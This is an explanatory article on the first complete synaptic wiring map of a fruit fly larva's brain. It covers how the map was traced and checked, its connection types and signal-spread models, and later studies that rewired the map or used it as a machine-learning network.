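# The larval Drosophila connectome, the first complete wiring map of an insect brain

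## How the larva's brain was imaged and traced

The larval *Drosophila* connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in the brain of one newly hatched fruit fly larva. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. Nobody had mapped a whole insect brain in this detail before.

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Most neurons grow two kinds of branches: dendrites, which mostly receive signals, and an axon, which mostly sends them. Signals cross between neurons at synapses, contacts where the sending cell releases a chemical and the receiving cell responds to it. In insects, one release site usually faces several receiving neurons. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. One can treat it as a network in which neurons are points and a line, called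 a connection, runs from one neuron to another wherever the first makes at least one synapse onto the second. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it.

### The animal and its brain

Researchers chose the larva as a compromise between size and behaviour. A first-instar larva, one that has hatched but not yet moulted, has a brain of roughly 170 by 160 by 70 micrometres, according to Gizmodo's *First Complete Map of a Fly Brain Has Uncanny Similarities to AI*. It can still learn to steer towards a smell that an experimenter has paired with sugar, and away from one paired with bitter quinine. It also selects between actions. *Useful road maps* (Eschbach and Zlatic, 2020) lists running, stopping, turning, hunching, backing up and rolling, the larva's most vigorous response to a predator.

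Researchers can also test the circuits they find on the map. Genetic tools let them label, activate or silence a chosen type of neuron, often a single left-right pair, and the transparent body wall lets them record neural activity while the larva crawls. The wiring keeps its proportions as the larva grows. Eschbach and Zlatic cite a comparison of pain circuits in an early and a late larva, in which the circuits had grown about fivefold but the neurons still received the same fraction of their synapses from each partner. A map of the youngest stage should therefore roughly hold for the older ones.

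The larva's central nervous system consists of the brain, the adjacent subesophageal zone, which contains feeding circuits, and beyond that the ventral nerve cord, which contains most of the neurons that drive muscles. Eschbach and Zlatic compare these respectively to a vertebrate's forebrain and cerebellum, brainstem, and spinal cord. They give a total of about 15,000 neurons, while Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2015) give 10,000 in *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila*. By either count, the brain holds about a quarter of the neurons or less.

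Signals enter the brain through 480 input neurons. Most come straight from sense organs, and Winding and colleagues count 242 for taste, 42 for smell, 29 for light and ten for temperature. A smaller group ascends from the nerve cord, carrying signals about touch, pain and body position. The remaining 2,536 cells are the brain's own neurons, and most of these are interneurons, whose cell bodies and branches all lie inside the brain. Some of them form the learning centre, or mushroom body. There, Kenyon cells, which represent stimuli, connect with neurons that deliver the teaching signal, mostly by releasing dopamine. Output neurons carry the learned value of the stimulus onwards. Another region, the lateral horn, encodes innate preferences. Signals leave the brain through descending neurons, which run to the subesophageal zone or the nerve cord, and through a few neurons that end in the ring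 gland, a hormone gland.

### What "first complete insect brain" means

According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Complete synaptic-resolution connectome of an insect larval brain*, three animals had complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses before 2023: the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the larva of the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis* and the larva of the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii*. None has more than several hundred brain neurons.

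Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) had already produced a much larger map of an adult fly, with around 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses, in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. But they had imaged only about half of the central brain, and they relied on the symmetry of the two hemispheres to argue that this half contained every central circuit. Many of their neurons are cut off at the edge of the imaged block. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* had covered the whole adult brain in 2018, but only as images, in which neurons must be traced to produce a connectome. The larval map covered a whole insect brain, with both hemispheres traced.

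The map stops at the brain's border with the subesophageal zone, which Winding and colleagues drew using the cell bodies of the lowest brain neurons, and it leaves out most of the nerve cord. Some press reports missed this, including one in Gizmodo that described the 3,016 neurons as the entire central nervous system. The count covers only differentiated neurons. It includes 102 immature cells that were still growing their branches, but not the small dormant cells that develop into adult neurons. The map shows only chemical synapses, not other forms of signalling between neurons.

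### From tissue to images

The map was traced from images that Ohyama and colleagues, at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, had already used to study what makes larvae roll away from danger. They dissected out the central nervous system of a single six-hour-old female, fixed it with glutaraldehyde and osmium tetroxide, stained it with a uranium salt to give contrast in the electron beam, and embedded it in resin. They cut the block into slices 50 nanometres thick with a diamond knife. A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through each slice, imaged them at 3.8 nanometres per pixel. Software then stitched the images together and warped neighbouring slices into alignment. The finished stack has 4,841 slices, covering just under a quarter of a millimetre of tissue. The dissection left behind the sense organs and muscles, so the stack contains only the inner ends of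 the sensory neurons, which researchers identified by their position and shape.

The image stack is 13 times coarser from slice to slice than within a slice. The finest branches of fly neurons, about 40 nanometres thick in the adult, are thinner than a slice, so a branch can shift considerably between one image and the next, or fade out. Schneider-Mizell, Gerhard and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila*, noted that the segmentation software of the time relied on local cues such as cell membranes and handled this kind of data poorly. A trained anatomist can also use knowledge of what a whole neuron looks like. The larval map is therefore based on tracing by hand.

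### Tracing the neurons

The tracers worked in CATMAID, a program that displays the image stack in a web browser, so people in different laboratories can work on the same tissue and see one another's tracings immediately. To follow a neuron, a tracer marks the centre of its cross-section in one slice, moves to the next slice and marks it again. The program links the marks into a branching line called the neuron's skeleton. Where a branch becomes hard to follow, the tracer can give the mark a low confidence value.

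People also marked the synapses. Winding and colleagues counted a synapse only if the images showed vesicles on the sending side, a T-shaped structure there that spanned several slices, a visible cleft between the cells, a dense patch on the receiving membrane, and mitochondria nearby.

Schneider-Mizell and colleagues had worked out where this sort of tracing goes wrong. A fly neuron has a backbone, stiffened by internal filaments (microtubules), and many fine twigs without them. The twigs receive most of the synapses, but each receives very few. On the motor neurons the team examined, the median twig was one micrometre long and had a single receiving site. Four people traced the same six neurons independently, and the team compared their consensus with the results of its own less laborious method, in which one person traces and others review. Both methods produced the same set of connections.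 With the less laborious method, tracers missed or truncated 91 branches, 89 of them twigs, and made seven false continuations.

In six neurons from the nerve cord of a different larva, the tracing method captured 88% of the twigs and almost 92% of the receiving sites. A strong connection spreads over several twigs, so missing one twig does not hide the connection. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues estimated that their method recovers more than 99% of connections with at least three synapses. This estimate applies to the brain only to the extent that neurons there are built the same way, but the team did find the same arrangement of twigs in the brain neurons they examined.

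Earlier studies had already traced about half of the neurons when Winding and colleagues set out to finish tracing the brain. Groups that shared the image stack had each reconstructed the circuits that interested them, including those for smell, vision and the learning centre. *Convergence of monosynaptic and polysynaptic sensory paths onto common motor outputs* covered feeding. Together, the earlier studies supplied 455 input neurons and 1,054 brain neurons, 1,509 in all. Scheffer and colleagues, using the larva as one of their examples, pointed out that many separate projects combined cover some regions well and miss others entirely.

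Winding and colleagues took a census to find the neurons that were still missing. Insect neurons arise in lineages, families of cells with a common ancestor, and each lineage enters the brain at a characteristic point. The team went through these entry points, located every cell body, and had several people trace outwards from each one until they had accounted for all the branch tips. This added 1,507 neurons.

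### Pairing left with right

Most neurons in one hemisphere of a fly's brain have a mirror-image counterpart in the other. These homologous pairs help researchers check a reconstruction, because independent tracings of the two cells should closely match. Researchers must first find each pair among more than a thousand candidates on each side.

Winding and colleagues used the wiring to propose left-right pairs of neurons. Let *A* be a table of the connections within the left hemisphere, in which the entry *A<sub>ij</sub>* gives the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and let *B* be the same table for the right. The goal of graph matching is to find the reordering *P* of the right-hand neurons that makes the two tables as alike as possible, by minimising ‖*A* − *PBP*<sup>T</sup>‖. There are too many orderings to try them all, since even 20 neurons have more than 10<sup>18</sup>.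 The algorithm starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so the result depends partly on the initial guess.

The team gave the matching algorithm 406 pairs from earlier studies as seeds, which every solution had to include, and ran it from 50 random starting points. They ranked the candidate pairs by how often they appeared across the runs and reviewed each one by hand. Confirmed pairs became seeds for the next round, and the team repeated the cycle until they found no more reasonable matches. In the end, 93% of the brain's neurons had a partner. Of the rest, 176 are Kenyon cells in the learning centre. Most Kenyon cells receive random combinations of smell inputs, which would explain why they have no obvious counterpart. Only 14 other neurons lacked a clear match.

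The team also tested the finished pairing without seeds, running the algorithm from 20 random starts and checking how highly it ranked each neuron's assigned partner. Both this test and a separate comparison of the neurons' shapes supported the pairing.

Proofreaders then used the pairs to decide where to look. If the left neuron had a branch that its partner lacked, they rechecked the images at that spot. Under the procedure described by Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, any correction has to be based on the images and not on the asymmetry alone, because partners do sometimes differ. They describe one neuron whose axon took the wrong route but still reached its usual target area, growing an extra dendrite on the way. Comparing partners also can't reveal a branch that tracers missed on both sides.

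### How complete the map is

Winding and colleagues classed more than 99% of the neurons as complete, meaning that tracers had reconstructed all their terminal branches and could tell axon from dendrite. However, only 75% of the annotated synaptic sites are linked to a neuron. The rest are mostly on small fragments of dendrite that nobody has joined to a cell, because the work is so laborious. A neuron can look complete while still missing one of these fragments if the images are ambiguous where the two should connect.

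Ohyama and colleagues faced the same problem in 2015 and calculated its effect. If a fraction *q* of synapses goes missing at random, a connection of *n* synapses disappears with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. In their circuit *q* was 18.5%, so a three-synapse connection had about a 0.6% chance of disappearing. With a quarter of synapses missing, as in the brain map, the chance is about 1.6% for three synapses and 0.1% for five. Real losses are not quite random, since synapses on one fragment go missing together. Still, they usually make a connection look weaker than it is rather than remove it. False synapses are much rarer than missing ones. When Ohyama and colleagues re-examined a random selection of their annotations, they found about one false synapse in 60.

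In the most direct test of the brain map, Winding and colleagues picked ten interneurons at random and proofread them in full, not only where the partners disagreed. Of the connections these neurons made, 74% did not change, and most of the others gained a few synapses. Ten cells out of some 2,500 is a small sample, and a change in one connection out of four matters to anyone who needs exact synapse counts. The result is reassuring for anyone who only needs to know which neurons contact which.

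The connectome comes from one larva. For a small sensory circuit in the nerve cord, Ohyama and colleagues traced the same neurons in a second larva. In one animal, 36 connections between cell types had at least two synapses and appeared on both sides of the body. All 36 also appeared on both sides of the other animal.

### Strong connections and weak ones

Two thirds of the connections in the brain are weak, with one or two synapses. About 18% have five or more, yet these strong connections contain 55% of all synapses.

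To find out which connections are dependable, Winding and colleagues checked whether each one had a counterpart of any strength between the matching neurons in the opposite hemisphere. Most weak connections had none, but over 80% of connections with at least five synapses did, as did over 95% of those with at least ten.

Symmetry is good evidence that a traced connection is real, because a tracing mistake on the left is unlikely to recur between the same two cells on the right. The evidence is not fully independent, since wiring helped to select the left-right pairs and proofreaders looked for mismatches, both of which raise the measured symmetry. Neither seems likely to create a false ten-synapse connection. Physiology also supports the strong connections, at least in the one circuit where Ohyama and colleagues compared a strong connection with a weak one. Pain-sensing neurons make, on average,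 more than ten synapses onto each Basin-4 neuron and about two onto each Basin-1. When the team activated the pain-sensing neurons, Basin-4 responded and Basin-1 did not.

For much of their analysis, Winding and colleagues kept only connections that appear in both hemispheres and supply at least 1% of the receiving dendrite's input, averaged across the two hemispheres. A connection that supplies 0.5% on one side and 2% on the other passes because its average is 1.25%.

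Winding and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether a weak connection found on only one side, such as a lone synapse on the left with no match on the right, is a tracing error or grew that way in this larva. If the error rates from 2015 apply, invented synapses explain little of the asymmetry. Missed synapses could explain more, because a quarter of the sites are unlinked, which gives a single synapse roughly a one in four chance of being missed. Weak connections also vary in *C. elegans*, which makes a biological contribution plausible. Such connections might help hold a neuron's voltage at a certain level, or contribute to differences in behaviour between larvae.

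The tracing is less complete outside the brain. The image stack includes the whole nerve cord, and Winding and colleagues followed the axons of the descending neurons into it and counted their output sites in each segment. By 2023, however, only the first abdominal segment, with 342 interneurons in the analysis, was close to fully reconstructed. The map still lacked most of the neurons that ascend to the brain from the other segments, so it understates the input the brain receives from the body.

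## What the wiring looks like

In the textbook picture of a neural circuit, a signal leaves one neuron through its axon and enters the next through its dendrite. To see how much of the larval brain fits this picture, Winding and colleagues had to find where the axon begins on every neuron. In flies, a stretch of branch without synapses usually separates the axon from the dendrite. For each neuron, an algorithm traced the shortest route along the branches from every input site to every output site, and picked out the stretch that the most routes ran through. People then checked the results. Over 95% of the brain's neurons had a distinct axon and dendrite.

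### Four kinds of connection

Axons usually send signals and dendrites usually receive them. But many axons also receive signals and some dendrites also send them, so two neurons can connect in four ways.

| Connection | Share of all synapses | Share of these connections with five or more synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Axon to dendrite | 66.6% | 23% |
| Axon to axon | 25.8% | 10% |
| Dendrite to dendrite | 5.8% | 10% |
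| Dendrite to axon | 1.8% | 3% |

A third of the synapses depart from the textbook axon-to-dendrite pattern, and most of those run from axon to axon. A synapse on an axon sits near the receiving neuron's output sites, where it can change how much transmitter the neuron releases. About 72% of brain neurons receive axon-to-axon input that appears in both hemispheres. This input is especially heavy in the learning centre, where dopamine neurons contact the axons of Kenyon cells. The insect learns when this dopamine input changes the strength of the synapses from Kenyon cells onto output neurons. Kenyon cells also synapse back onto the axons of dopamine neurons, and onto one another.

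Dendrite-to-axon connections mostly run against the overall direction of signal flow. The team defined that direction with an algorithm that orders all the neurons from sensory to output so that as little synaptic weight as possible runs backwards. In 63% of cases, a dendrite-to-axon connection sends a signal back to a neuron whose axon connects to the sender's dendrite, which is the usual arrangement.

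Winding and colleagues used only axon-to-dendrite connections, the most common and best understood kind, for most of their pathway analysis. This leaves out a third of the synapses, including the direct connections between Kenyon cells and dopamine neurons.

### Sorting neurons into types

Winding and colleagues also sorted the brain's neurons into 93 types using only their connections, this time of all four kinds. They wanted to group neurons with similar partners, whether or not they contact each other. For example, the neurons that carry information about smells into the brain work as parallel channels and belong in the same group even if they exchange few signals.

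The team first split the network into four tables of connections: within the left hemisphere, within the right, from left to right and from right to left. They replaced each connection's strength with its rank so that a few very strong connections would not dominate. Spectral embedding then turned each table into coordinates, giving every neuron one set of 24 numbers as a sender and another as a receiver. Multiplying one neuron's sending numbers by another's receiving numbers and adding up the products roughly recovers the connection between them. Neurons with similar partners end up close together. The team rotated the left and right coordinates into alignment, combined them, compressed the result to ten numbers per neuron and averaged each homologous pair so that both members would land in the same group.

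Next came the splitting. The algorithm takes a set of neurons and fits its points in two ways, as a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and as a mixture of two. Two clouds nearly always fit better, because they have more adjustable parameters, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion supplies one:

BIC = *m* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *m* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of points and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. In this form of the criterion, a lower score is better. If the model with two clouds scores lower, the algorithm splits the set and repeats the test on each part. It doesn't split sets of fewer than about 32 neurons, and it stops when the tree of splits reaches a depth of eight.

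The count of 93 types depends on the tree's depth and the cutoff for splitting a group. A deeper tree or a lower cutoff could have produced more types, and cutting the same tree nearer the root gives fewer. The cutoff limits which groups can split but not how small the resulting groups can be, and a few types contain only one left-right pair of neurons.

Neurons in the same group tended to have similar shapes, even though the clustering had not used shape. The team's similarity score averaged 0.80 within groups, where random pairs would score 0.5. The clustering even separated Kenyon cells by the number of claw-like endings on their dendrites, which reflects the order in which the cells were born. The number of groups depends on the method, however. Betzel, Puxeddu and Seguin (2024), in *Hierarchical communities in the larval Drosophila connectome*, fitted the same map with a stochastic blockmodel,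 a statistical model in which a neuron's group determines its chance of connecting to neurons in any given group. They found seven nested levels, with 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 36 and 77 groups, which matched the 2023 clusters only in part.

Marta Zlatic, one of the project's leaders, suggested in Dattaro's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* that connectivity is the best way to tell neurons apart. But the 2023 paper leaves open whether wiring, shape, gene expression or function best defines a neuron type, and notes that many of the 93 groups contain neurons whose function and gene expression are unknown.

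### The signal cascade

A map of direct contacts does not immediately show where a signal could go after several connections. Winding and colleagues estimated this with a model they called the signal cascade, adapted from one that researchers had used for epidemics and for the spread of information between people. The model takes the strength of connections into account, whereas a search for the shortest path between two neurons counts a path through three single synapses the same as one through three strong connections.

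In the cascade simulation, every neuron is inactive, active or deactivated. The user picks which neurons are active at step zero, for example all those that sense smell. At each step, every synapse from an active neuron onto an inactive one has an independent 5% chance of transmitting. A neuron becomes active at the next step if at least one synapse onto it transmits. The neurons that were active are then deactivated for the rest of the run, so each fires at most once. The user can also choose stop neurons, which can become active but pass nothing on. The team ran each cascade 1,000 times and counted a neuron as receiving the signal if it became active in most of the runs.

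If a neuron receives *k* synapses from the currently active neurons, all of them fail with probability 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, so the neuron becomes active with probability

*P* = 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>

The probability is 5% for one synapse, 23% for five and 40% for ten, and it passes 50% at 14. The synapses can come from different neurons, so 14 active neurons with one synapse each have the same effect as one active neuron with 14.

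The probabilities multiply over several hops. In an isolated chain of three neurons joined by two connections of 14 synapses each, the signal gets from the first neuron to the last in only about 26% of runs, so the last neuron does not count as reached. Each connection would need 24 synapses for it to count. In practice, long routes mostly pass the test because many run in parallel and give a neuron several chances to become active.

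The team stopped its cascades after either five or eight hops. The longest pathway shown to work in a living larva, from pain-sensing neurons to the dopamine neurons of the learning centre, had five hops. Eight hops was roughly the depth of the brain, since signals from the senses rarely needed more to reach the descending neurons that run to the nerve cord.

The cascade model treats excitatory and inhibitory connections alike, so two inputs that would cancel each other in the animal add up in the model. Electron microscope images do not show the sign of a synapse directly, though software can now often infer the transmitter, and from it the likely sign. In the adult fly, *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* reports 94% accuracy per neuron in identifying the transmitter. Winding and colleagues justified leaving out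 the sign on the grounds that larval neurons have a baseline level of activity, which inputs can raise or lower, so inhibition also transmits a signal. This is reasonable if the question is whether one neuron can influence another, but the cascade does not show whether that influence raises or lowers the second neuron's activity.

The model also assumes that every synapse has the same transmission probability, 0.05. The team had grounds for using synapse counts as a measure of strength, because counts predict the area of contact between two fly neurons well. There is no comparable evidence for the value of 0.05, and a higher value would let signals reach more neurons. Each step in the model represents a hop between neurons rather than a length of time. Because each neuron can fire only once, the model cannot represent sustained activity, such as a signal circulating in a loop.

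Later versions relax some of this. In *Cascades and convergence*, Betzel (2026) ran a similar spreading model on the adult fly's connectome and let signals from different senses cooperate or compete, but still presented it as an abstract model for generating hypotheses.

### From the senses to the output neurons

Sensory signals do not have far to travel. Using only strong connections found in both hemispheres, Winding and colleagues counted the fewest hops from any input neuron to each neuron in the brain. They found 545 neurons one hop away, 1,410 at two hops, 377 at three and only 16 at four. The output neurons are no further from the senses than the rest:

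| Output neurons running to | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cord | 13% | 52% | 34% |
| Subesophageal zone | 53% | 38% | 5% |
| Ring gland | 46% | 29% | 21% |

The few percent missing from some rows probably belong to the 188 brain neurons that the team could not place, either because they were immature or because their only input came from subesophageal neurons of unknown function. The count starts where a signal enters the brain, so it leaves out the synapses, at least one, that signals about touch, pain and body position have already crossed in the nerve cord.

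Sensory neurons usually connect to output neurons through longer paths as well as the shortest one. The strong connections alone contain 3.6 million routes of up to six hops from sensory to output neurons. In the cascades, signals usually took three to six hops to reach the descending neurons that run to the nerve cord, and each of these neurons typically received signals from the same sense through paths of three different lengths. Taste and smell had the shortest routes overall. Of the 16 neurons furthest from the senses, 14 contact these descending neurons directly, so a descending neuron can receive both barely processed sensory signals and some of the most heavily processed signals in the brain.

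Signals from different senses mix early. The team ran a separate cascade from each sense and recorded which senses reached each neuron. Only 14% of neurons received signals from just one sense within five hops, and 12% within eight. Most neurons one hop from the senses have direct input from only one type of sensory neuron, but longer paths bring in other senses. Just over a third of the projection neurons, which carry signals onwards from this first relay, received signals from only one sense. All the dopamine neurons of the learning centre received signals from every sense.

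"Several senses" overstates the variety of input in some cases, because the team's twelve categories separate warmth from cold, and taste on the outside of the head from taste in the throat. Another 315 neurons received no signal strong enough to count. Many of them have dendrites in the subesophageal zone, which is outside the map, so they may still receive sensory input there. A neuron that a smell signal can reach in the model may not respond to smells in the animal, especially if the signal arrives by a long route.

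### Loops and hubs

A neuron in the cascade never fires twice, so a signal cannot return to its source within one run. Winding and colleagues therefore looked for recurrence by running cascades of up to five hops from individual neurons, then checking which of the neurons they reached could signal back to the source. By this test, 41% of brain neurons are recurrent, meaning that they receive signals back from at least one of their direct or indirect targets.

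The percentage depends heavily on how a loop is defined. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, counted every synapse, allowed paths of any length, and found that 2,825 of 3,013 neurons (94%) belong to a single core in which each neuron can reach every other. The 41% figure counts only neurons in axon-to-dendrite loops short and strong enough to pass the cascade's test, and is probably closer to what matters for behaviour.

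Loops are also far more common than chance would produce. Therianos rewired the core at random 1,000 times, keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and its total output. In the real network, 26% of connections have a direct connection in the opposite direction, compared with 2.5% in the rewired networks. So the fact that some neurons have many partners does not fully explain the two-way connections.

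Winding and colleagues then scored each neuron by the fraction of its direct and indirect targets that signal back to it. The dopamine neurons of the learning centre had the highest average, 57%. (Dattaro's article reports the 57% as the share of dopamine neurons that are recurrent, which is a different quantity.) The neurons that feed back onto the dopamine neurons averaged 51%, the learning centre's output neurons 45%, and the convergence neurons, which combine learned and innate values, 42%. Projection neurons averaged 1.2%.

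Kenyon cells scored only 0.1%, but the score excludes axon-to-axon synapses, so it misses the loops that Kenyon cells and dopamine neurons form by contacting each other's axons. The low score shows only that Kenyon cells receive almost no feedback on their dendrites.

Many of the brain's hubs are also closely connected to the learning centre. Winding and colleagues defined a hub as a neuron with at least 20 strong partners on its input side or its output side, a threshold 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Output hubs tend to lie near the senses, and input hubs near the brain's outputs. Only 26 left-right pairs are both, and 19 of those (73%) either receive input directly from the learning centre's output neurons or contact the neurons that deliver its teaching signals.

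With only 26 pairs, a slightly different threshold could shift the percentage noticeably, but Betzel and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They compared the map with 1,000 randomised networks to look for a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that connect to one another more than their numbers of partners would predict. When they included all four kinds of connection, they found a rich club among neurons with more than 172 connections. It was rich in Kenyon cells and in the learning centre's input, output and feedback neurons. Kenyon cells appear in it partly because links within the club are disproportionately axon to axon.

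### Between the hemispheres

Nearly all neurons have their dendrites in the same hemisphere as their cell body, but 39% send their axon to the other hemisphere (15% only to that side, 24% to both). Among the 26 pairs of two-way hubs, 88% of neurons send their axon to the other hemisphere.

To see how much the two sides of the brain mix, Winding and colleagues started cascades from the sensory neurons of one side only. The signals crossed to the other side within two hops, and 81% of neurons received input from both sides. The team also repeated the cascades with some connections deleted. Deleting connections between hemispheres reduced the signal reaching the descending neurons of the nerve cord more than deleting connections within a hemisphere did. The difference was small for the brain as a whole, and for the neurons that run to the ring gland, deleting connections within a hemisphere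 reduced the signal more.

Neurons that project only to the opposite side tend to contact others of the same kind, so a signal may cross the brain several times. In 24 homologous pairs, the left and right neurons contact each other directly and form a loop across the midline. Most of these pairs lie close to the descending neurons or to the learning centre. Seven pairs of neurons with axons on both sides have completely different targets on the left and right.

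### Signals back from the descending neurons

Many descending neurons contact other brain neurons before they leave the brain, including 37% of those that run to the nerve cord and 66% of those that run to the subesophageal zone. Each contacts only six to eight brain neurons on average, but those that run to the subesophageal zone together have 320 direct targets in the brain and 1,284 at two hops, about half of all brain neurons.

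Signals from the nerve cord's descending neurons reach all the dopamine neurons of the learning centre and 90% of the feedback neurons that contact them, mostly through indirect links. The team found only one type of dopamine neuron that a descending neuron contacts directly, and two more types that its signals reach in two hops.

Signals also return to the brain from the nerve cord. In the first abdominal segment, some descending neurons contact ascending neurons, which then contact descending neurons in the brain. Winding and colleagues called this pattern a zigzag because the chain never ended at the neuron that started it.

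### What the circuits might do

Gerald Rubin, who led the work on the partial adult connectome and was not involved in the larval study, told Dattaro that analyses like these offer ways of thinking about how the brain might work, not the answer. Winding and colleagues propose functions for much of what they found, but some of these proposals have much stronger support than others.

The best-supported example is a hub called MBON-m1, which combines learned and innate values. It computes an overall value by comparing input from neurons that encode positive values with input from neurons that encode negative ones. Earlier experiments had shown that larvae tend to approach when MBON-m1's activity rises and to avoid when it falls. Several other hubs receive similar inputs, and the team suggests, based on their wiring alone, that they may also compute how good or bad a stimulus is likely to be.

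The team interprets the signals from descending neurons as efference copies, which are copies of motor commands that carry information about upcoming movements to the rest of the brain. This would help explain why the activity of dopamine neurons tracks movement in both flies and vertebrates. But the same dopamine neurons also receive signals about body position, which could produce the same correlation. Recording from these neurons in a moving larva while silencing one of the two inputs could distinguish between the explanations.

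The function of the loops depends largely on whether their connections excite or inhibit, which the cascade does not take into account. If the two members of a left-right pair excite each other, they could keep a signal going and act as a short-term memory. If they inhibit each other, they could compare what the two sides of the body sense. The wiring is compatible with both. The team also suggests that the mixture of short and long paths gives a small brain more computing power, an idea borrowed from artificial neural networks. They suggest that neurons with different targets on each side help the larva turn.

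In one zigzag, earlier experiments had shown what the first and last descending neurons do. Activating the first makes a larva stop, and activating the last makes it back up, a sequence larvae often perform. The ascending neurons between them could help trigger backing up once the stop is under way, but nobody has tested whether the sequence fails without them.

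## What models built on the map can and cannot do

In the discussion of their paper, Winding and colleagues compare the larval brain to artificial neural networks. These are computer models made of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well.

The comparison with artificial networks is based on the larva's mix of short and long paths from the senses to the output neurons. In a plain artificial network, each layer receives input only from the layer before it. A residual network adds shortcuts that carry the input around a block of layers and add it to the block's output. A U-Net, often used to outline objects in images, compresses an image through a series of layers, expands it again, and sends detail from the early layers straight to the late ones. Winding and colleagues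 point out that features can become too abstract in deep layers and that shortcuts bring back the simpler ones, so a shallow network with shortcuts can outperform a deeper one without them. A brain with few neurons cannot have many layers, and they suggest that layer skipping may make up for this.

They make a similar argument about the brain's loops. A recurrent network feeds its output back in at the next step, so it can use the same units for several stages of a computation. Nested loops could therefore also compensate for a lack of depth.

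The larva's wiring diagram resembles that of a residual network, but the parts may work differently. A residual shortcut carries an unchanged copy of the signal, whereas a short path in the larva runs through other neurons that can alter the signal or reverse its effect. Engineers also value residual shortcuts because they make networks with dozens or hundreds of layers easier to train, but the larval brain is only about eight hops deep. Almost any densely connected network, even a random one, contains paths of several lengths, so showing that the larva's wiring has an advantage requires comparing it with networks that have the same number of neurons and connections in a different arrangement.

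### Rewiring the larval brain

Therianos made this kind of comparison in June 2026, using the core of 2,825 neurons that can all reach one another. The model gives each neuron an activity level and updates all of them at every step *t*:

**x**<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − α)**x**<sub>*t*−1</sub> + α tanh(*W***x**<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *B***s**<sub>*t*</sub>)

**x** lists the activity levels, **s** is the outside input and *B* determines which neurons receive it. *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, multiplied by a scaling factor shared by all connections. The tanh function keeps each response between −1 and 1, and α, set to 0.9, controls how quickly new activity replaces old. Therianos chose the scaling factor so that activity fades slowly once the input stops. The model treats all connections as positive, and nothing in it is fitted to data from individual neurons.

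The main control was a set of 1,000 rewired networks in which every neuron kept its number of partners and its total output. A stricter set of 1,000 also preserved the number of connections between each pair of 18 cell classes. The loosest control was a random network that matched the larval connectome only in size and number of connections.

The overall response hardly depended on the exact wiring. Therianos divided the largest amplification possible in a single step by the long-run amplification, and got 1.325 for the larva, 1.309 on average for the rewired networks and 2.079 for the random one. The larva and the rewired networks had similar ratios partly because the rewiring preserved each neuron's total output, which limits how much a network can amplify. But they also had almost the same number of independent activity patterns when every neuron received input.

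The exact wiring mattered much more for where activity went. Therianos fed noise into the core through 80 neurons that send signals to it and receive none back, then counted the neurons that became active:

| Network | Share of the core that became active |
|---|---|
| Larval connectome | 20% |
| Rewired within cell classes | 39% |
| Rewired, keeping partner numbers and total output | 67% |
| Random | 100% |

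The difference was largest in the learning centre, where only 6.5% of Kenyon cells became active in the real network, compared with 95% in the networks rewired within cell classes. Activity stayed more confined in the real network than in the rewired ones even when Therianos assigned excitation and inhibition at random. These results do not show how a larva responds to a smell, because the smell-sensing neurons are inside the core and were not among the 80 inputs.

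One test examined a computation that neuroscientists already attribute to the learning centre. Smell signals there fan out from a few projection neurons to many Kenyon cells, which should make different smells easier to tell apart. The model reproduced this effect. The average correlation between the activity patterns for different smells fell from 0.83 in the projection neurons to 0.68 in the Kenyon cells, and the fan-out raised the number of independent dimensions in the activity by a factor of 1.42. However, when Therianos rewired the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells, the factor was still 1.37 on average, well within the spread of the results. Any similar fan-out with a firing threshold would have about the same effect.

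In *Measuring the functional complexity of nanoscale connectomes*, Wang, Randel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using exclusive-or, a logic problem in which an output neuron must respond differently when exactly one of two inputs is active than when both or neither are. They counted how many combinations of two sensory neurons and one output neuron could solve it. The count was high for the real connectome, but it was also high for artificial ones generated with the same network statistics.

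### The map as a machine-learning network

Other researchers have given the larval network tasks that no larva performs. In *Biological Processing Units* (2025), Yu, Qin and colleagues kept the connections between neurons fixed and trained only the weights leading into the sensory neurons and out of the output neurons. Joshua Vogelstein, a co-author of the 2023 map, was on the team.

The larval network correctly classified 98% of handwritten digits on MNIST, a standard test, and 58% of small colour photographs on CIFAR-10, a harder one. The baseline, an ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights and a fixed random layer in the middle, scored 97% and 52%. This is weak evidence for the value of the larva's wiring, because the larval network processes each image over several steps while the baseline passes it through once, and the two also differ in how sparse their connections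 are. A rewired connectome would have been a better control.

Two further results suggest that the details of the wiring were not essential. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the network up to fivefold, accuracy on the photographs kept rising. Yet a statistical model had generated the extra neurons from little more than connection numbers and the average wiring between sensory, internal and output neurons. When the team fed images in through one sense at a time, with few training examples, 26 neurons that sense respiration did better than 29 that sense light.

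It is even harder to tell what the connectome contributed to the team's chess results, though they look more impressive. After training on 10,000 games, one model solved 59% of chess puzzles, far more than standard Transformer models solved with so little data. But the team supplied each position as a graph that already marked the possible moves, including captures and defences, so the model did not have to learn these from the games. A separate trained network then processed the graph before the connectome received any input. Another version solved 91.7% with the help of a conventional search six moves deep. Yu and colleagues did not report results with a random network in place of the connectome.

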